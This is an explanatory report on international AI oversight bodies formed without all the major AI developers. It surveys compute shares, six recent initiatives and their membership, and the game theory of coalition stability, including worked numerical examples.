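# Participation in international AI oversight bodies formed without all major developers

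## Who builds frontier AI, and what it means to found a body without them

An international AI oversight body is an organisation that sets standards for AI developers, checks whether developers meet them, or convenes states when developers fail to meet them. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed many such bodies since 2023 and have founded a few with modest powers. Some of the parties with the most AI to oversee have often stayed out. The same problem occurs in other fields. For example, the International Criminal Court has operated since 2002 without the United States, Russia or China.

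Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A "major developer" can be a state that hosts this work, chiefly the United States or China, or a company that does it. These states and companies do not always want the same thing. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the UN Security Council of dangers to humanity from the technology they build. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, recounts that in the same chamber Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. A body's founding group is the states or companies that create it and write its first rules. An absent power is a state or company outside the body whose conduct matters most to the body's purpose.

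### What an oversight body does, and in what legal form

An oversight body can do some of its work with little help from the developers. A committee can write a standard for safety testing without any AI company taking part, though the standard may be poor. Verification, which means checking by agreed methods that a party is keeping its commitments, needs far more from them. For AI, it would probably require access to models, company records or data centres. Convening states in a crisis helps only if the right states attend. To impose sanctions, members need something to withhold, such as access to their markets, and they usually have to withhold it themselves.

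Published information is a weak substitute for access. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. It also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing the size and training time of several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing went into a model, but they can learn little from that estimate about what the model can do or how its developer tested it.

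Founders can choose among several legal forms. One is a treaty organisation, which rests on an agreement that binds a state once the state has formally approved (ratified) it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, is an example. A state that missed the founding can join later by accession, on terms the members set. The People's Republic of China joined the IAEA in 1984, 27 years after the agency began work.

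Governments at a summit can also set up an informal group by declaration, which needs no ratification and creates no legal duty. At the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023, 28 nations agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. Voluntary pledges require even less. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration security testing and other safeguards. In 2026, companies promised the Trump White House internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight, and Trump called these pledges "morally binding". Companies can also found an industry association, as four of them did with the Frontier Model Forum in 2023.

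Early proposals mostly assumed a single large institution. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's co-founders suggested an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Less than a year later the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged that the search for one solution had faded. It predicted a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions, each with its own membership and none with authority over the others. If that is right, partial membership is normal in AI governance rather than a result of bad diplomacy. The IAEA is a poor guide to how a body with partial membership would work, because the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it from its first year.

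### Whose absence matters

Compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is the easiest ingredient of frontier AI to measure. Customs and production data in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection by the research group Epoch AI, suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is still growing, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

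China's total is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute. An oversight body trying to determine how much compute China has would start with that uncertainty.

Few of the states most likely to found a body host much AI computing hardware. Germany, Japan and France were once leaders in conventional supercomputing but now play marginal roles in AI clusters, according to a May 2025 count by Epoch AI. Taiwan is the main exception among smaller players because one company there, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, so a body inside the UN system would struggle to include it.

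China is much closer to the United States when measured by number of models. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These numbers come from a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, which is not exhaustive and includes models below the frontier. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg that draws on the same database. The two countries are closest in performance. As of March 2026, the top model, from Anthropic, led its nearest Chinese rival by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI.

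The concentration is just as marked among companies, although it depends on whether one counts the owners or the users of chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. On that estimate, even a body that all five had joined would have left more than half of the compute with other users. The laboratories' share may grow. In the article's illustration, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, and they hold about 80% of it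 within five years.

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, so an association of American companies would have excluded the world's third most prolific developer.

Open-weight models make it harder to decide which developers an oversight body must include. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. These models are only months behind the frontier, so a body cannot ignore them for long. The average lag since January 2026 has been four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. For cyber skills, where the lag matters a good deal, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. Epoch AI also reported that month that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the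 Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in performance, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, which reports the finding, also quotes an industry executive who expects the gap to vanish soon. Epoch AI's series does not support that forecast, since its average lag was around three months in October 2025 and four in the spring of 2026. A fairly stable gap of some months is the safer reading.

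On these numbers, a body would probably lose more without the United States than without China, and most without both. A body that included the United States but not China could oversee most of the world's compute and the leading companies. Its rules would govern a new capability for perhaps four to seven months before someone outside released a downloadable model that matched it, and for less time if the rules slowed the leaders down. A body that included China but not the United States would miss about 70% of the chips. A body with neither would have almost no frontier development to oversee, and its influence would have to come from its members' markets, the supplies they sell, or how persuasive its standards are.

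### Four ways of being absent

An absent power may be outside for quite different reasons:

- It never signed. In 2026 twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, and neither the United States nor China signed.
- It signed but never ratified. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the Senate rejected it in 1999, and the country has not ratified it since.
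- It withdrew. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, at the end of 2018 and so had no vote when the members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.
- Nobody invited it. China is not a member of the G7 group of rich democracies and had no part in the code of conduct for AI developers that the group issued in October 2023.

Founders can do something about some of these absences but not others. When a government has signed but not ratified, its diplomats have usually helped write the text, and the obstacle may be a domestic legislature that foreign founders cannot persuade. A member that withdraws stops contributing, and it may return on its own terms. The United States, for example, rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 but, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2024, had still not adopted the recommendation on AI. Founders alone, however, decide whom to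 invite. The United Kingdom chose to include China in its 2023 summit, a decision the Carnegie paper calls prudent on the ground that wider participation can temper rivalry.

### Why founders go ahead

Waiting for all the major developers to join could mean long delays, judging by the UN's talks on conduct in cyberspace. Governments first convened an expert group in 2004, and according to The Indian Express column, it took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms, including one against attacking other states' critical infrastructure. AI capabilities shift every few months, so an agreement that took eleven years would be out of date when it was finished. The Carnegie paper makes a similar point about treaties, arguing that for many AI issues they will be impossible to negotiate and ratify in the short and medium term.

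Founders may also want more demanding rules than the absent powers would accept. Where decisions need consensus, the least willing member limits what can be agreed, as when the cyber experts deadlocked in 2016–17 over self-defence and humanitarian law. A smaller group that already agrees can go further. The Carnegie paper supports this approach for some tasks and lists three things that can justify a narrow coalition: shared values and objectives, relevant AI capabilities, and speed. Most of the twenty countries that signed the 2026 call could claim shared values and objectives, and speed, but the capabilities are largely elsewhere, so demanding rules among states with little frontier AI would restrain very little of its development.

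Some founders hope to put pressure on those who stay out. The European Union's AI Act is an example of this approach within a single jurisdiction. Its rules carry fines and apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An international body whose members formed a large enough market could attempt the same. It could do little about a developer willing to give up that market, or about a model that users can download.

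Countries also compete to lead AI governance. In October 2023 China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, and the G7 released its own principles and code soon afterwards. China has since proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the Carnegie paper, such rivalry corrodes broader cooperation, above all between the United States and China. It can also split negotiations, as it did with the cyber talks in 2018, when the UN General Assembly set up a Russian-sponsored working group, open to every member, alongside a new expert group backed by the United States. Yet both groups reaffirmed the same eleven norms in 2021, and a permanent UN mechanism has since succeeded the working group. The split did less damage than one might have feared, perhaps because the norms were not binding.

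The Indian Express column draws two conflicting lessons from this history: consensus norms need the principal adversaries to take part, and a process that takes a decade is too slow for AI. It proposes that middle powers build an architecture that both giants can join later, which is roughly what most founders of partial bodies say they are doing. Whether this plan is sound depends first on how founding a body without the major developers affects who joins later and who pays in the meantime. Earlier bodies can help to answer that question.

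AI may differ from the problems that earlier international bodies were set up to handle. Two states and a handful of companies account for most frontier AI development, so an oversight body needs fewer signatories than a climate treaty does, but it can hardly do without any of them. Private companies do the work, and some of them have asked for more oversight than their government will accept. Relying on others to join later is also risky, because models that anyone can download trail the frontier by months, while accession to earlier bodies has sometimes taken decades.

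## The AI bodies and declarations founded so far: who joined and who stayed out

Since 2024, governments have launched six international initiatives that oversee AI developers in some small way or could grow into bodies that do. Only one, a pair of UN forums, includes both the United States and China, and they belong because every UN member does.

| Initiative | Date | Founding group | Task | Legal force | Outside |
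|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Compare and improve ways of testing models | None | China |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | 9 countries and the EU on the first day | Keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty; binds states that ratify | China |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Yearly scientific report; yearly meeting of governments | None | Nobody, but the US voted against the panel's members |
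| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 countries, 38 by November | Cooperation and help for poorer countries | Treaty; binds states that ratify | The US; at the signing, every G7 and EU country |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission | Ask for testing, common standards and study of a new institution | None | The US, China, Britain, France |
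| Paris Call | November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | Joint evaluation framework, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms | None | The US, China, Google, Meta |

### Summit declarations

Governments have also issued general declarations at the AI summits, and far more states have signed some of these. The United States, China and Britain were among the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. The declaration runs to about 1,300 words and outlines the risks of advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023), but it gave developers no standard to meet.

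At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers were more specific. They agreed that severe risks could arise if frontier AI gave meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories, including the United States and India but not China.

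The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, had the opposite result. China, Germany and the EU were among about 60 signatories of the closing statement, while the United States and Britain declined to sign, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). The statement went well beyond safety to cover topics such as openness, ethics and sustainability. On safety, it mostly refers to earlier work. In the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signatories commend the two earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there.

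The Americans gave no immediate reason for declining to sign, according to the Reuters report in teiss' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. A British government spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, this means Britain stayed out because the text was too weak.

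In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China again signed the same declaration, along with 84 other countries. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but made no concrete commitment to regulate it. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an AFP report, notes that critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

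### The network of safety institutes

In 2023 Britain announced the first government institute for testing AI models, and other countries followed. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to link these institutes (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*). The British and American institutes were already working together. In their founding text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), the governments wrote that policy needs a reliable and reproducible body of evidence on AI safety.

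According to the UK government, the members planned to share what they know about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to monitor harms and safety incidents. They took on no legal duty, and the network has no right of its own to examine a model. It depends for information on what companies show the national institutes and what those institutes may pass on.

The members first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. Kenya had joined since the Seoul signing, while Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not among the initial members. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Each country pays for its own institute.

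Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the Trump administration turned its US counterpart into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes technical work that a government hostile to AI regulation can still support, and the change probably made it easier for the United States to stay. If so, the other members gave up fairly little, since measurement was already most of what the network did. They would find it harder to turn the network into a body that judges whether a model is safe enough to release.

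### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its framework convention on AI, a binding treaty, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, the United States and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

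Parties commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The obligations apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the same obligations or address the risks through other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties may exempt activities that protect national security, and research and development is largely exempt until a system is in use. These exemptions made the treaty easier for the United States to sign. They also exclude much of the work that an oversight body for frontier AI would want to examine, which happens inside private companies before release.

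Eleven non-member states negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention alongside the Council's members and the EU: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. No African state took part, and neither did China. A state that did not negotiate can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if the Council invites it with the unanimous consent of the parties. Governments in Africa and most of Asia can therefore complain that they would be accepting rules they had no say in. India has stayed out of the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime for a similar reason, partly because it did not help draft it.

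### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN's two forums are open to everyone and have correspondingly modest powers. The General Assembly created both without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence once a year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others. Neither forum deals with military AI.

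The disagreement came in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. China, Russia and the main European allies of the United States voted in favour. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but the United States had no veto in the Assembly and the panel went ahead.

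The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to the Brookings briefing guide *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the UN convened all 193 member states, within weeks of a G7 meeting in Évian, France, where frontier AI executives sat at the table with the leaders of a handful of rich democracies.

By September the panel had published a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control. Guterres then encouraged experts from frontier AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel needs their voluntary cooperation because it cannot require companies to provide information. American opposition could matter more for this cooperation than it did in the vote, since most leading laboratories are American.

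### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of the six that a major developer state founded on its own initiative. China proposed it at its annual AI conference in 2025. No country had formally announced membership until the treaty signing in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

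Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists all 29 signatories. Twelve are in Asia, including China, and ten are in Africa. The others are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela in Latin America, and Belarus, Russia and Serbia in Europe. The G7 and EU were absent, and several other states with serious AI ambitions also stayed away from the signing, including India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. India's absence is the most awkward because Xi presented the organisation as a response to the Global South (the developing countries).

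WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) adds that the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's summary mentions no inspections or penalties. It also gives no voting rule or scale of contributions, which would show how far Beijing controls the organisation and who pays for it.

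The count of founding members later rose. In November 2026 the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of 38 founding members. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) relays the briefing on a personal news page. Most likely, nine more states signed after the ceremony and China counts them as founders. Guo also said that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying, which suggests that few if any others had done so. Xi had announced in July that the organisation had come into being, but in November Guo was still promising to work towards its physical operation.

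Guo described WAICO's early work as practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South, which means helping governments acquire skills and technology. This work involves no checks on the companies that build frontier models. WAICO may still develop common approaches to safety and technical standards, which would make it an oversight body in the weakest sense. It would then have an advantage over the Western groups, none of which includes China. So far, no Chinese developer has had to accept any obligation because of WAICO.

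WAICO is also less of a closed bloc than its membership might suggest. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. The next day, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the same event and said WAICO could become a leading international institution. Two months later, he also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for a different institution.

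### The call by Finland and Norway

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. The full text, on the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) page, takes up less than a sheet of paper and makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
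2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The third request almost exactly matches the definition of an oversight body, but the leaders asked states only to explore it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call creates no agency, testing regime or thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate these.

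Press counts of the signatories differ, mostly because reporters count different things. There were 22 signatures at the launch, from leaders of 20 countries, according to the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

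On 28 October, Støre and Stubb held an online follow-up meeting with leaders from 31 countries, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). This higher figure counts attendance, not endorsements of the call. Romania's foreign minister took part, for example, although Romania was not on the launch list. Some of the newcomers may have endorsed the call since the launch, because it remains open to leaders of other countries. Experts from interested states are to study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*.

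None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) was on the launch list. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign. Von der Leyen also signed, but her signature did not commit France or Italy. These absences are a serious problem for a group that wants UN members to build the institution.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France got companies to sign the same declaration as governments. About 50 people joined a meeting on 9 November 2026, most of them by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries that signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere,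 Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, according to a Canadian statement reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026).

One official list, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the signatory countries and leaves out Sakana AI. The Dutch officials probably copied a list of participants in the talks. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Emirati report that draws on the French presidency, names eight countries whose leaders joined Macron's talks. Those eight and France make up the nine countries on the Dutch list. The same report gives six signatories. The other three countries could have signed overnight, but Stanciuc still counted six later on the day the Dutch page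 appeared.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but neither the United States nor China signed. No official EU representatives took part, although the EU has the most detailed binding rules for AI developers of any jurisdiction in the meeting.

Google and Meta are the most conspicuous absences among the companies. SpaceX, which owns the world's largest AI data centre, did not sign either, nor did any Chinese developer, including Alibaba and Z.ai. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released the most notable models in 2025, and only OpenAI signed. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft signed. The signatories include two of the leading laboratories, more than any group of governments had managed to enlist without the United States. Several of the other companies that signed build specialised products or models well behind the frontier.

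The Élysée presents its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) as a basis for concrete cooperation, and some of its commitments are concrete. Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focusing particularly on cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use, which most outside rules do not cover.

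Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows some outside testing may not have to change anything. The signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements for incident reports and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no common limit on the risk a developer may take. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

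Another weakness of the promise to comply with safety standards is that it relies on "competent national authorities" to establish or recognise those standards and oversee compliance. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the home authority is part of the US government, which did not sign. Canada or France could still set conditions for models used on their territory, but a rule about training would depend largely on the US government.

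### Which states join, and what they join

Canada has the fullest record of participation. It belongs to the institutes' network and signed the Council of Europe convention, the Nordic call and the Paris Call. Norway signed the last three. Five of the six countries in the Paris Call had already signed the Nordic call in September, so the Paris Call in November added only one country, France. Its main addition was the companies. France has hosted two AI gatherings and signed the text of both, but it did not sign the Nordic call, which two smaller countries drew up. Governments may prefer declarations that they host.

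Most of these repeat signatories are wealthy middle powers that gain a say in the rules and give up little, because the duties fall mainly on companies in other countries. Canada, home to Cohere, and France, home to Mistral AI, have more at stake, and both companies signed the Paris Call.

A few states belong to groups that look like rivals. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa all signed both the WAICO agreement and the Nordic call, and Kenya is also in the institutes' network. Norway has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains (Norwegian government, *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). Nearly three dozen countries have signed a Pax Silica declaration on AI regulatory policy (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*). Governments evidently do not yet feel forced to choose between groups, but that may change if one group adopts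 binding rules that conflict with another's.

The United States joined both of the 2024 initiatives under President Biden and none of the three new ones in 2026 under President Trump. China has signed three of the four summit declarations and founded its own organisation, but it has joined no smaller group that Western governments started. It had no chance to join some of them, because it was not among the states that launched the institutes' network or negotiated the convention. The Nordic call and the Paris Call, however, are open to newcomers. India has signed summit texts, including the one from the summit it hosted, but was not among the first signatories listed in July, September and November 2026.

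Participation seems to fall as texts place more demands on developers. At New Delhi, 86 countries signed a declaration that contained no commitments. Leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing and possible verification, and six countries joined companies in making specific promises. Legal form matters less than one might expect. The Paris Call has no legal force and attracted six countries. WAICO is based on a treaty and attracted 38, probably in part because membership places few visible demands on any country's AI industry.

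These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Summit hosts invite dozens of governments and spend months negotiating a text, while Macron's meeting was a video conference held in one afternoon, and its declaration was only weeks old at the start of December. The American withdrawal also coincided with a change of president, so stricter texts don't fully explain it. And Britain signed a declaration in Seoul in 2024 but refused a vaguer one in 2025. Still, the only texts that both the United States and China have signed are those from Bletchley and New Delhi, and neither commits them to tests, inspections or limits on what their companies may build.

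## How a state decides whether to join when a major power is absent

A government deciding whether to join an international body has to compare membership with staying outside while other states go ahead. Staying outside is often the better choice, because when other states restrain a dangerous activity, the states that did nothing are safer too. Economists use the term free riding for benefiting from others' restraint or payment without contributing. No authority can force a state to sign a treaty or remain in one, so an agreement lasts only as long as its members think they are better off in it. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition self-enforcing. They developed the theory in the early 1990s to explain treaties on cross-border pollution, but it applies to any restraint that also benefits outsiders.

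### When a coalition holds together

The founding papers are Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In the standard version of the theory, each state decides whether to join a single agreement open to all. The members then choose the policy that maximises their combined gain, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

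Write M(n) for the net gain of each member when the coalition has n members, and F(n) for the gain of each outsider. A stable coalition meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: M(n) > F(n − 1). A member gains more by staying than it would as an outsider to the smaller coalition it left behind.
- External stability: F(n) > M(n + 1). An outsider gains more by staying out than it would as a member of the larger coalition.

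Carraro and Siniscalco treat an agreement's profitability as separate from its stability. An agreement is profitable if its members do better than they would with no agreement, but a profitable agreement can still collapse.

In an example with ten equal states, a state that restrains itself gives up 3.5 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to every state, including itself. A state acting alone would give up 3.5 units to gain 1, so it does not restrain itself. In a coalition of n members that all restrain themselves, each member gains n − 3.5 units overall, which is positive only if the coalition has at least four members.

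| Members | Do they restrain themselves? | Net gain per member | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | Yes | 6.5 | No outsiders |

With four members, no state gains by joining or leaving. If a member left, the other three would stop restraining themselves, and the state that left would lose its 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4. A coalition of five is unstable because any member could leave and get 4 instead of 1.5 while the other four continued to restrain themselves. Every larger coalition is unstable for the same reason. Even in a coalition of all ten, a state that left would get 9 instead of 6.5. So four states restrain themselves and six do not, and the ten together gain 26 out of a possible 65.

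In this simple model, the stable number of members is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up, so the coalition shrinks as the benefit grows. If each state's restraint were worth 2 to every state, full cooperation would give each state 16.5, but only two would join. If it were worth 0.4, nine would join, though the gain from full cooperation would be only 0.5 each. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett calls it depressing that cooperation is often hardest where the gains from it are largest. According to his *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others. If the dangers of frontier AI are as great as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the Security Council, the simple model predicts a small coalition.

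In a laboratory experiment, coalitions grew when the return from cooperating rose, although theory predicted they would shrink. Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, put 80 students into groups of ten and paid them according to their choices. In each round, students could join a coalition, which then voted on whether to put all its members' money into a project that benefited the whole group. When the return from the project was low, the theory predicted four members and the average was 3.5. When the return was twice as high, the theory predicted two members, but the average was 5.1.

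Burger and Kolstad also ran rounds with a one-in-three chance that the project would pay nothing. Coalition size barely changed, although students contributed somewhat less. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where governments disagree about how large the risk is. But the students were playing for about $20 and, unlike governments, did not face voters or rivals. The coalitions also raised contributions only from 41% to 48% of the money. The experiment gives reason to distrust the precise prediction, but it is little evidence that free riding is unimportant.

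Economists have also disputed the theory's pessimism. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the thesis of "small stable coalitions" with a more optimistic one, in which a coalition of all states can hold together. The optimistic result depends on the remaining states ceasing to cooperate as soon as one leaves. In the example, the leaver would then get nothing, so nobody would leave. But the other nine states would each gain 5.5 by continuing to cooperate, so their threat to stop is hard to believe. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, adds that optimistic models do little to explain why global environmental cooperation has gone so badly.

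Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments can bring more signatories into a coalition only if states also commit themselves in some way to staying. Suppose the four members each offer 0.7 to a fifth state. The newcomer gets 4.3 inside instead of 4 outside, and each of the original four gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. But without a commitment to stay, any of the original four could then leave and get 4, provided the others carried on.

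### Small states and a missing giant

The example represents frontier AI poorly because its ten states are all alike. Suppose instead that there are eight small states, each doing little of the dangerous activity. When one of them restrains itself, its own payoff falls by 1 and every state, including itself, gains only 0.1. A small state acting alone therefore loses 0.9 overall. If all eight act together, each gains 0.8 but still loses 0.2 overall, so no coalition of these states is worthwhile, whatever its size.

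The example can be extended to include a large state that would lose 3.5 by restraining itself and give every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. Acting alone, it would end up 0.5 worse off. If the eight small states also restrained themselves, it would receive 3.8 and end up 0.3 better off, while each small state would end up 2.8 better off. All nine would gain from a deal, but the order in which they act matters. If the small states restrain themselves first and without conditions, the large state gains 0.8 by staying out and only 0.3 by joining, so it stays out. If they promise to act only when the large state does, it gains 0.3 by joining and nothing by staying out.

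When a body is founded without the major developers, restraint by the founders is a weak way to attract the absent powers, and may even give them a reason to wait. It would also achieve little in the meantime, because the founders have so little of the world's AI compute. They would do better with a conditional promise, such as a clause that keeps a treaty from taking effect until certain states have ratified it.

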